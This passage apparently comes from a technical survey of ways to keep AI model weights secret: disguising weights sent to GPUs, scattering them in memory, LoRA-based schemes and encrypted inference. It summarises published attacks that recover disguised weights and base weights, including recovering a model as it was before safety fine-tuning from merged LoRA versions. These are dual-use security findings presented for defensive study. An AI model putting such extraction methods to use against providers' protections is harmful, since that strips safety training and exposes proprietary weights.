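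Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. The enclave gives the GPU a disguised matrix W′, the GPU calculates XW′, and the enclave converts the result into XW. This conversion has to take less computation than multiplying X by W, because otherwise the enclave might as well do that multiplication itself.

Shuffling the columns of W and multiplying each by a secret number meets this condition. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the GPU performs 67,108,864 multiplications per token. The enclave undoes the scaling with only 8,192 divisions and then puts the results back in order.

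*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of disguise leaves too much visible. If a column of weights is pictured as an arrow, scaling changes its length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, so a disguised column still points almost the same way as the matching column in the public model.

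The researchers tested five ways of disguising the weights on four models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT, using seven datasets. Their attacker had the public model, the disguised weights and a small amount of labelled data collected by querying the protected model. The attacker's copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made from the protected model's outputs alone, while copies made from unprotected weights performed 1.70 times as well.

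Wang and colleagues then proposed a disguise called ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction by adding a multiple of one secret vector. Against their own attack, ArrowCloak leaked only about 10% more than a model held entirely in the enclave and had 2.83 times less overhead. They also argued that removing the disguise was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

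About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak and found that its hardness argument ran in the wrong direction. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors requires a proof that any method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors. ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their own equation to look like Learning with Errors.

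The practical weakness was that every column received a multiple of the same vector, which left a pattern across the matrix. Liu and colleagues needed only the public model and the disguised weights, and did not have to query the protected model. In six tests, they recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden column positions. Their copies of the text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs.

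They also tested a stronger version that uses many secret vectors instead of one. With 512 vectors, a stolen copy of BERT agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But the enclave has to correct for every vector. For a BERT matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, the work per token is:

Correcting for 512 vectors: 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications

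The original calculation: 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiplications

At that strength, it would be cheaper for the enclave to do the original multiplication itself.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explained why such schemes keep failing. They showed that seven published disguises use only four cheap operations, and that any affordable combination of these has the form:

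W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few weights, L adds a mask built from a few vectors, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. All four preserve much of the information about the columns' directions.

The researchers attacked five of the published disguises and the general form on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Their attacker had the public model, the disguised weights and at most 1% of the training data. The stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy for every disguise, compared with 91.1% for copies made from unprotected weights and 62.5% for copies made without the disguised weights.

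LoRO was among the schemes that failed. Xiong had reported that with LoRO, an attacker could steal no more than one who saw only the model's answers, and that the protected model took only 1.49 times as long as an unprotected one. Like ArrowCloak, LoRO had looked secure against the attacks its designers tried. Replacing the disguise regularly, a common precaution, can help the attacker, who then sees the same weights disguised in several ways.

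Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both the rows and the columns. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%, but they tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it is secure in general. It is also slow, taking 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT in their prototype. The GPU's calculations took about 5 milliseconds of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on work inside the enclave and moving data in and out of it.

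### Amulet

According to *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues), schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the enclave so often, while the fast schemes are insecure. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims to avoid this trade-off. It disguises the whole model and exchanges data with the enclave only twice per inference, however many layers the model has.

After the usual attestation and key release, the enclave decrypts the weights, disguises them and places the result in ordinary memory. For layer i, with weights Wᵢ, it stores:

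W′ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ

The Q's are secret random matrices. Each number in W′ᵢ is a mixture of weights from across the original matrix, whereas the disguises that take less computation leave most columns recognizable.

An inference then has three stages:

1. **Masking the input.** The user's input X goes into the enclave, which subtracts a fresh random matrix T and multiplies the result by secret matrices on both sides. The GPU receives P(X − T)Q₀, and a correction prepared in advance removes the effect of T after the first layer.
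2. **Running the model.** The GPU works through all the layers without going back to the enclave. Leaving T aside, the first layer gives (PXQ₀)(Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁) = PXW₁Q₁. The two Q₀ terms cancel, and the output carries the mask Q₁ that the next layer expects.
3. **Unmasking the result.** The enclave removes the last masks and returns only the final answer, such as a category, without the model's scores for the alternatives.

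The steps between the large multiplications are harder to disguise. One common step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which gives the wrong result if the numbers have been mixed together. For such steps, Amulet enlarges the matrix with extra random factors and temporarily replaces the mixing with shuffling. The GPU applies the function to each number and then restores the mixing. Each of these steps takes four extra matrix multiplications, which cause much of the slowdown.

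Mao and colleagues state their security claim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(W; O₁, …, Oₜ) = 0

W stands for a layer's weights, and O₁ to Oₜ for everything the attacker observes about that layer over t queries. A value of zero means the observations reveal nothing about the weights, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. ArrowCloak's designers claimed only that recovering the weights would take too much computation. If Amulet's claim holds, a public version of the model would not help an attacker.

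The claim depends on several conditions:

- The enclave must keep the random matrices secret and must not leak through side channels.
- The enclave must choose fresh masks for every inference.
- The random matrices must come uniformly from all invertible matrices. Strictly, no such uniform distribution exists for matrices of real numbers. Amulet draws the entries from between −1 and 1, so the theorem describes an idealized version of the software.
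- The theorems treat one layer at a time, and the paper extends them to the whole model with a short general argument.

ArrowCloak's mathematical argument also looked convincing until other researchers examined it, so Amulet's proof needs the same scrutiny. The later attacks provide little evidence for or against it. Liu and colleagues concentrated on ArrowCloak, and Zhou and colleagues did not test Amulet, whose full mixing also falls outside the four operations they analysed.

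Mao and colleagues measured Amulet's speed on a laptop with Intel SGX and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 GPU, using twelve models from AlexNet to GPT-2 XL. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the same GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for the GPT-2 models, regardless of size. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, and its final answers matched those of the unprotected models in every test.

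The disguised models take up more space. ResNet-18 grew by 32%, but ResNet-152 tripled, from 223 to 677 MB. The enclave also has to prepare the masks. For the smallest GPT-2 model, disguising everything took 4.5 seconds, and preparing fresh masks for each later inference took 0.723 seconds. A device can do this while it is idle.

This preparation could become a problem for chatbots. In the tests, GPT-2 judged whether a text was positive or negative, which takes one pass through the model, whereas a chatbot needs a pass for every token it writes. If each pass needed fresh masks at the measured rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would require:

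1,000 × 0.723 seconds = 723 seconds, or about 12 minutes of preparation

### Rearranging weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* is an enclave-free software defence for rented servers. It assumes that the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor and drivers can be trusted. The attackers it considers are outside that machine's software, working either from another tenant's server or GPU or through a device on the connection between processor and GPU. They may obtain raw data from the GPU's memory, but they lack the records of where each part of the model is stored.

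Those records hardly matter without protection, because serving software puts weights in long, continuous stretches of memory in a predictable order, and an attacker can infer from this how they fit together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills the GPU connection with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

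The researchers tested CloakLM with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3 models on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. By default, more than 90% of the address ranges they examined were continuous in physical memory, and CloakLM reduced this to under 3%. Their attacker already knew the model's architecture and could check its reconstruction against a correct answer. The attacker reassembled 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time with it.

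The researchers simulated the traffic for the attack on the connection instead of using a physical device. The original attack copied a small two-category classifier perfectly, but shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than random guessing.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay while the models answered requests. The filler traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or nearly two minutes for a 100 GB model, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Repeating the scattering during use protects better against someone who keeps watching, but doing it too often slows the service.

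The paper presents CloakLM as a way to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The filler traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is not long for an attacker with continuing access. CloakLM also hides only how the 2 MB pages fit together. Each page still holds about a million two-byte weights, unencrypted and in their original order, so a better method of reassembling the pages could defeat CloakLM.

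Anyone who controls the host's software can look up the arrangement, so CloakLM cannot protect a model from a customer who runs it on their own server or from a cloud company that abuses its control of the hypervisor. It could add some protection to confidential GPU mode, which also leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory.

### Whose weights a split protects

The attacks on split models that used a public reference model all targeted private versions of models that anyone could download. *Game of Arrows* justifies this choice by citing the prohibitive cost of training a language model from scratch. The secret in these tests was what private training had added to a public base, which corresponds to the customer's contribution in a personalization service. For a provider such as Google, however, the main secret is the base weights.

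TEESlice is fast because the large public part of the model can run outside the enclave. If the base were secret and the customer's adapter were not, the enclave would have to hold the base. Only the adapter could run outside, and that would save almost nothing because an adapter is so much smaller than its base.

The findings about readable layers also apply to a closed base model. If a provider kept only the last layer in an enclave, anyone with access to the GPU could read all the others. The attacker might still have to reconstruct the missing layer, but would already have most of the base weights.

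Attackers in these studies could compare the disguised weights with a public model, so their success rates do not carry over directly to a base model whose weights have never been released. But the studies did not test such a model, so they are not evidence that the lightweight disguises would protect it. The advantage of an unreleased base might also be temporary, because if an older version leaked, a newer version fine-tuned from it could be exposed to the same kind of attack.

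Even a perfect result in these tests would mean less protection for a commercial language model. The researchers aim to leave attackers no better off than if they had only the model's answers, and in most of the tests those answers were a small number of category labels. A chatbot returns long texts, and the distillation campaigns described earlier collected millions of them.

Amulet's guarantee does not require a public base model, so it could in principle protect a closed one. The largest model in its tests, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the largest closed models. A provider with suitable servers would usually do better with confidential GPU mode, which reduced throughput by well under half in the benchmarks above. Amulet is more useful on phones and laptops, whose GPUs cannot be part of an enclave, but the closed models small enough to run there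 are unlikely to be a provider's most valuable ones.

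## Giving customers an adapter or a finished fine-tuned model

Customers lose a hosted model when the provider closes the service, so some want a file they can keep. The provider could give them the adapter alone or a complete model with the adapter merged into the base weights. It could also give them a weakened stand-in for the base model to use for their own training. Each kind of file reveals a different amount about the base weights.

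### A merged model

A merged model contains almost all of its base. LoRA often changes only some of a model's matrices and leaves the rest identical to the base. The matrices it changes can also stay very close to the originals. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on conversations. Their figures imply that LoRA typically changed each weight in the matrices it modified by about 0.00005. For comparison, rounding a weight of around 0.01 to the bfloat16 format can introduce an error of 0.00003. A customer with a merged version of a closed model could therefore run it, copy it or train it further, much as they could with the base.

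A customer who received a merged model would lack the exact base weights, but an attacker can recover them from several merged models. Developers had assumed that nobody could separate the base from the adapter after merging. Horwitz and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails, using a method they named Spectral DeTuning. The attack requires the full weights of several models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same base model. It does not require the separate adapters, any training data, or running the models.

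They tested three parent models: the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Mistral-7B. The table converts their results into a typical error per weight.

| Parent | Fine-tuned for | Merged models used | Distance of one merged model from the parent | Distance of the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Various image-recognition tasks | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
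| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Particular subjects and styles | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B | Conversation | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B | Human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These errors are too small to matter in use. On a scale where 0 means no visible difference, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the parent model's, while those from the fine-tuned models averaged 0.514. Recovering Mistral-7B took under five minutes on a cluster of older gaming GPUs.

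Spectral DeTuning works less well when the adapters have high rank and the attacker has few models. In one series of tests on ViT, the mean squared error rose from about 10⁻¹⁶ at rank 8 to 10⁻⁵ at rank 32, where the attack recovered almost nothing. The ranks do not have to match, since the attack produced a close copy from six Stable Diffusion models with ranks from 8 to 100. The method does not cover full fine-tuning, which the researchers consider probably the hardest case.

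The researchers got the Stable Diffusion models from Civitai, a public website, so they did not need anyone's cooperation. If a provider gave each customer one merged model, an attacker would have to persuade several customers to share theirs, or become a customer and order several versions.

For most commercial purposes, a thief would have little reason to recover the base model, since one merged model is already nearly as useful. Recovering the exact base matters more when fine-tuning has removed something from it. Horwitz and colleagues worried mainly about safety training. A company that applied it through LoRA and published several versions could expose the model as it was before that training. In 2024 they knew of no model family released this way and of no defence against the attack. They noted that a company cannot take back models it has already published, and suggested that developers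 might find a training method that forces an attacker to collect an impractical number of models.

### LoREnc

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, May 2026), by a team mostly from Samsung, proposes such a defence for phones and similar devices, whose owners can read the stored weights. LoREnc damages both the base and the adapter before they reach the device. It keeps the small pieces needed to repair them, called restoration keys, in an enclave or similar hardware on the device.

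The provider prepares the files as follows:

1. **Damaging the base.** For each protected matrix W, the provider finds the four strongest components, the simple patterns that account for most of the matrix's size. It subtracts their sum, L, and puts only the remainder, W̃ = W − L, on the device.
2. **Compensating in the adapter.** The provider adds L to each customer's adapter BA, so that the damaged base and the new adapter together give the right result.
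3. **Splitting the adapter.** The four strongest components of the new adapter become the restoration keys, K_B and K_A. The rest, B′A′, goes into ordinary storage. A random rotation makes it look like any other adapter, so that a casual inspection does not show that the provider used LoREnc.

With the keys, the device calculates:

W̃ + B′A′ + K_B K_A = W + BA

An authorized user gets exactly the adapted model but never the base without an adapter. For the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in the earlier LoRA example, the keys hold 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.1% as many as the matrix. Their small size keeps LoREnc's overhead low, but it also leaves nearly all the information in the base in readable storage.

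Without the keys, Stable Diffusion produced shapeless images and GPT-2 kept repeating a single fragment of text. Stable Diffusion's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. With the keys, five Stable Diffusion adapters produced the same results as before, apart from negligible rounding errors.

Ahn and colleagues then tried to undo the damage in two ways, the first of which was Spectral DeTuning. LoREnc kept the recovered weights far from the originals even when the attacker had many adapters, but two simpler ways of choosing the keys failed to do so.

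The second was ordinary fine-tuning of the damaged base on up to 100,000 images. The table gives the results for different numbers of removed components, along with the slowdown on a Samsung phone. The undamaged model scored 0.267.

| Components removed | CLIP score before the attack | After fine-tuning on 100,000 images | Extra time on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 0.2% |
| 4 (default) | 0.118 | 0.231 | 0.2% |
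| 16 | 0.127 | 0.220 | 19.0% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.187 | 28.1% |

The paper describes the repaired model as far below the original. But at the default setting, the attack regained about three quarters of the lost score:

(0.231 − 0.118) ÷ (0.267 − 0.118) ≈ 0.76

The attack made only one pass through the images, so an attacker who made more passes might do better. LoREnc still resisted the attack much better than NNSplitter, an older defence that the same attack reversed completely with 1,000 images.

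The advertised overhead of under 1% applies to the default setting. On Sana-0.6B, a compact image model, dogs and aeroplanes were still recognizable after four components were removed, so the researchers had to remove 16. Removing 16 slowed Stable Diffusion by 19% on the phone. Because the phone had limited memory, they timed only the model's middle block, and they did not separately report the overhead of keeping the keys in an enclave.

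With LoREnc, Ahn and colleagues aim for "practical empirical resistance" to known ways of extracting weights, not cryptographic proof that recovery is impossible. They exclude attacks that use side channels or leaked keys. Despite its name, LoREnc is therefore closer to the disguises in the previous section than to ordinary encryption. The part it subtracts from the base has the same form as the masks that Zhou and colleagues found too weak, although the attacks on those masks relied on a public reference model.

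Such resistance can be weak, as another scheme for releasing altered weights shows. TaylorMLP transformed some of a model's layers so that the model's owner could publish them without revealing the original weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) recovered most of the hidden weights in models from the OPT and Llama families, using at most $0.22 of computing per model.

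### Training on a weakened copy

A provider can also keep the full model and let the customer train on a weaker substitute. This protects the customer's data as well, because the training examples never leave the customer's premises. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, introduced the idea:

1. **Splitting.** The provider separates the model's outer layers, usually the first two and last two, from the middle.
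2. **Weakening.** It removes many of the middle layers. If it can afford to, it then trains the remaining ones to imitate the full middle, a form of distillation. The result is the stand-in, which the paper calls an emulator.
3. **Training.** The customer receives the outer layers and the stand-in, and trains the outer layers on its own data while the stand-in stays fixed.
4. **Returning.** The customer sends the trained outer layers back, and the provider plugs them into the full model.

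The stand-in only has to give roughly the right direction for updating the outer layers. The customer can also train a small LoRA adapter on the outer layers. For GPT-2 XL, this reduced the trained weights from 123 million to 410,000 with no loss of quality. Training was 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and used 5.6 times less memory.

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plugged-in model should beat the untuned one, since otherwise training would be pointless. It should also beat the tuned stand-in, since otherwise the customer would keep using the stand-in. And it should perform nearly as well as a fully fine-tuned model. The table gives average accuracy on the paper's eight question-answering tests.

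| Model | Untuned | Tuned stand-in | Plugged into the full model | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, distilled stand-in | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, distilled stand-in | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B, layers removed only | 48.5% | 35.6% | 53.0% | Not measured |
| BLOOM-7.1B, layers removed only | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.1% | Not measured |

All four models meet the first two conditions, and the smaller two come within two points of full fine-tuning. But the distilled stand-ins are only two to three points behind the full models, and a customer might accept that gap to own the file. The gap is nearly zero for image classifiers. On a test of recognizing pets, the tuned stand-in for EVA scored 96.24% and the full model scored 96.48%.

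A better stand-in improves the customer's training, but it also leaves the customer with a better model. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score for predicting text in which lower is better. Distillation improved the plugged-in GPT-2 XL from 19.69 to 14.94, but it improved the stand-in more, from 30.48 to 17.64. The gap between the two, which was meant to protect the provider, shrank from 10.8 points to 2.7. Compressing the middle of the model by pruning or by storing its numbers less precisely left no significant gap.

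The gap also does not measure how many base weights the customer has. For OPT-6.7B, the provider sends the four outer layers and 18 of the 28 middle ones unchanged, so the customer receives 22 of the 32 original layers (69%). For BLOOM-7.1B, the customer receives 16 of 30. The stand-ins perform poorly because layers are missing, but the remaining layers are real base weights. The attacks on split models in the previous section show how much an attacker can do with most of a model's layers, at least when a related model is public. Xiao and colleagues admit that they have not fully shown that the method leaks nothing, and call for research into whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the stand-in and the outer layers.

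Later papers mostly tried to build better stand-ins with fewer resources. *PEMA* (2023) objected that the customer still has to handle a large file and the provider has to run distillation. *CRaSh* (2023) groups middle layers that do similar work, keeps one from each group and reuses the kept layers in place of the removed ones.

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes removing layers at regular intervals, because some layers matter much more than others. Its system learns which layers matter least and replaces them with small networks that keep the remaining layers working together. It also simplifies the remaining attention layers, which weakens the stand-in but still lets it guide the training. The paper reports nearly the same accuracy as full fine-tuning, with better protection for the model.

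*GradOT* (Yao et al., 2025) builds its stand-in without any training and sets the balance between privacy and usefulness with a single number, which someone still has to choose. It also keeps the original measure of protection, the difference in performance between the stand-in and the full model. That difference does not show whether someone could recover the full model's weights, which is what a provider that wants to keep them secret needs to know.

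A provider could avoid the problem by sending nothing from its own model. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) proposes training an adapter on an open model and moving it to another model without retraining, and gives closed models as one possible use. The method relies on similarities in how different language models direct attention between words. Its adapters take those attention patterns as input, so they are not ordinary LoRA files.

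### An adapter alone

An adapter is of little use to a thief without its base model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), which presents a way to convert adapters between models, explains that an adapter does not work on a different base without conversion or retraining. For the same reason, a customer who keeps an adapter cannot run it if the provider retires the base.

An adapter file usually names its base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked the configuration files that accompany public adapters and found that they sometimes contradict the website's description. One adapter listed as compatible with Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3.

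Removing the base model's name from an adapter does not hide which base it was trained on. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained 168 adapters on seven versions of CLIP, an image model, for eight tasks. Adapters with the same base and task tended to change the weights in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical. Adapters from different bases had a similarity of almost zero. By comparing each adapter with others whose base they knew, the researchers correctly identified the base of all 168, even when the known adapters were for different tasks.

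This could help a provider after someone steals its weights. If the thief publishes an adapter trained on the stolen copy, the provider can compare it with its own. *Origin Tracer* (2025) offers a related test, which checks whether a complete model was made by applying LoRA to a particular base. The test requires the base, which the provider has.

An adapter reveals part of the model's architecture, which a provider may want to keep secret. The adapter's matrices have to fit the weight matrices they correct, so their dimensions show the width of those layers, and a full set of adapters shows the number of layers. Researchers had to query GPT-3.5 Turbo to find its width, which an adapter for that model would have shown.

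None of these studies recovered base weights from an adapter alone, and an adapter is far too small to contain a copy of them. A leaked adapter is a greater risk to the customer than to the provider because it can reveal information about the customer's training data. *W2T* (2026) predicted characteristics of that data, such as facial features in a set of portraits, from adapter weights, and *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) worked out how many examples the customer had used. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that an adapter's capacity to store information limits what it can expose about the data.

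## Personalization under encryption

A customer with an adapter still needs someone to run the base model, and whoever runs it normally sees the customer's data. Cryptography can prevent this without an enclave. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and two-party computation lets two organizations compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Attaching a device to the memory bus does not defeat either method, because neither relies on a chip to keep data secret. But most research on both aims to protect the customer's data rather than the provider's weights.

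### Multiplying a number without reading it

Most current homomorphic encryption systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients each. The principle also works with single small numbers in place of the polynomials, but such small numbers provide no security.

Suppose a customer wants to multiply its secret number, 6, by a provider's weight, 7. The customer's key is 37, and all results wrap around at 10,000, so only the last four digits count.

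1. **Encrypting.** The customer scales 6 up to 600 and adds a small random error of 2. It then picks a random number, 1,234, and subtracts that number times the key: 602 − 1,234 × 37 = −45,056, which wraps around to 4,944. It sends the provider the pair (1,234, 4,944).
2. **Calculating.** The provider multiplies both numbers by 7 and gets (8,638, 4,608).
3. **Decrypting.** The customer calculates 8,638 × 37 + 4,608 = 324,214 and keeps the last four digits, 4,214. Dividing by 100 gives 42.14, close to the correct answer of 42.

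The provider never sees the 6 or the key. Without the random error, anyone who collected enough ciphertexts could find the key with ordinary algebra. But the multiplication also increased the error from 2 to 14, and after enough multiplications the error would be too large to recover the answer.

CKKS therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called levels. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server must perform a bootstrap, which refreshes the ciphertext without decrypting it. With the settings in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a bootstrap leaves 13 usable levels and takes 0.37 seconds on an H100 GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

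### Multiplying with split secrets

In two-party computation, both sides take part in the calculation. One common method splits each value into two random-looking shares that add up to it.

To prepare for the same multiplication, a cryptographic set-up gives the customer a random 4 and the provider a random 2. It also splits their product, 8, into 3 for the customer and 5 for the provider. Neither side learns the other's numbers.

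1. The customer sends 6 − 4 = 2.
2. The provider sends 7 − 2 = 5.
3. The customer calculates 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, and the provider calculates 2 × 7 + 5 = 19.

The two shares add up to 42. The messages reveal nothing about the 6 or the 7 if the random numbers come from a large range that wraps around. The parties can leave the result in shares and continue with the next step, but each multiplication needs fresh random numbers.

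Secure multiparty computation needs much less processing than homomorphic encryption, but the parties have to keep exchanging messages. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) names the many rounds of communication with the customer as a major drawback. Versions that divide the work among several servers also depend on the servers not colluding.

### Running a transformer layer

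Most language models are transformers, which consist of many similar layers. *AEGIS* (2026) describes how each part of a layer works under homomorphic encryption. The layer first multiplies the encrypted input by weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. The server can read the weights, so this step resembles the example above. Attention then multiplies queries by keys. Both are computed from the customer's encrypted data, so the server has to multiply two ciphertexts, which takes more computation. The feed-forward part of the layer again multiplies encrypted values by readable weights.

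Non-linear steps come between these multiplications. Softmax turns attention scores into proportions using exponentials and a division, normalization uses a square root, and activation functions apply a non-linear curve to each value. CKKS can only add, multiply and move values around within a ciphertext, so designers have to approximate these functions with polynomials. Kanpak and Unat use a polynomial of degree 47 for GELU, one of the activation functions. Calculating it takes at least six multiplications in a row, which uses nearly half the levels available between bootstraps.

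Larger models make the approximation harder. Park and colleagues explain that a few internal values in these models are far larger than the rest, so the polynomial has to be accurate over a wider range and needs a higher degree. They reduced these extremes without retraining the model, by adding special tokens before the prompt and spreading large values across many coordinates.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-linear steps take more than 70% of the time when a model generates text under encryption. It moves some of these steps to a second encryption scheme that looks up results in a table. For a softmax over 1,024 values, moving only the division cut the time from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds.

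Non-linear steps are also a problem for two-party computation. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) used homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and multi-party computation for the rest, and found that the non-linear steps were the bottleneck. Replacing them with simpler ones made the system five times faster and reduced communication by 80%, but changed the model.

### Whose secrets the encryption protects

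In the homomorphic example, the provider could read its own weight throughout, and providers can also read their weights in the systems for language models. Jayashankar and colleagues, Kanpak and Unat, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) all assume that the server holds the weights in plaintext and the customer sends encrypted data. As in ordinary hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay secret from the customer only because they never leave the server.

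This arrangement does not protect the weights from whoever controls the server. A cloud company or a dishonest employee could still copy them. If the customer owns the server, as with Gemini on a customer's premises, the encryption would hide the customer's data from the customer and leave the weights readable.

To hide the weights from the host, the provider would have to encrypt them too, and every multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts. Timings from *MOAI* (2026) give a rough idea of the extra cost. In each layer of BERT, a small language model, its GPU version performed two kinds of matrix multiplication:

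Readable weights: 36 × (128 × 768 × 64) = 226 million multiplications in 10.2 seconds

Two ciphertexts: 12 × (128 × 64 × 128) = 12.6 million multiplications in 8.55 seconds

Each multiplication of two ciphertexts therefore took about 15 times as long. The matrices have different shapes, so the ratio would not carry over exactly to encrypted weights.

Storage would also grow. Even unencrypted weights take up far more space once the server has converted them into the polynomials that CKKS needs. Jayashankar and colleagues put the converted weights of Llama-3-8B at 112 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the original weights at two bytes each. They compressed the converted weights to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in them. Encryption removes this repetition, so encrypted weights in the same layout would need at least 112 terabytes.

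It is also unclear who should hold the key. If the provider encrypted its weights under the customer's key, the customer could decrypt any copy it obtained, and it would already have a copy if the model ran on its own server. If the customer encrypted its data under the provider's key, the provider could read the data. The two could share a key that works only when both take part, but the provider would then have to help decrypt every answer. None of the language-model systems whose overheads are given below encrypts the weights.

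### Speed and accuracy

EncryptedLLM (2025) used a GPU to run GPT-2, a small, early language model, on encrypted prompts. According to the survey *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025), it was much faster than CPU versions and lost little accuracy on three standard tests. Estimates of the slowdown from homomorphic encryption have fallen rapidly. *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (2024) put it at nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost a factor of a million. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 systems, put it at roughly four, or a factor of ten thousand.

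Newer systems can process a prompt for Llama-3-8B in under a minute on several GPUs. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by automatically planning how to divide the work among GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on storing the data more compactly. The table gives times for prompts of about 128 tokens.

| Tested by | Hardware | Time for the prompt |
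|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues, without encryption | One B200 | 0.02 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | One B200 | 241 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |

On a single B200, encryption made the model about 12,000 times slower. Confidential GPU mode reduced throughput by less than 40% in the benchmarks above.

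A delay of under a minute is acceptable for some work. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest predicting disease risk from a patient's genome, or helping a law firm find relevant documents in a client's files without viewing all of them. A personalized model that only has to classify a document could work this way, since it needs a single pass. A chatbot needs another pass for every token it writes:

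| Tested by | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 |
| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 |
| Yu, Ding and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 311 |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 |

These figures are hard to compare. Park and colleagues encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 prompt tokens. Both Yu teams timed parts of the calculation separately and estimated the total from those times. When Yu, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the *Cachemir* system for comparison, they got 490 seconds per token, five times the figure in the original paper, although the two papers share several authors.

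Kanpak and Unat's system looks slowest, taking 77 minutes to produce the first token and about nine minutes for each later one. In earlier systems, the customer decrypts the model's scores for the next token, chooses a token, encrypts it and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses the token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is finished.

Suppose a customer wants an answer of 500 tokens. With Park and colleagues' system, after the 85 seconds needed to process the prompt, it would take:

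With encryption: 500 × 33 seconds = 16,500 seconds, or 4 hours 35 minutes

Without encryption: 500 ÷ 69.14 tokens per second = 7.2 seconds

Dong and Wang measured the unencrypted speed on a single GPU, for a model twice as large. Producing the encrypted answer would also occupy eight GPUs.

Special-purpose chips would help, but not enough to close the gap. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with simulated results for three published chip designs. The GPUs matched CraterLake, while eight Cinnamon chips would be 4.4 times as fast. Jayashankar and colleagues also argue that these designs cannot run models as large as Llama-3-8B, because such models do not fit in the chips' memory and the chips cannot fetch parts of them as needed.

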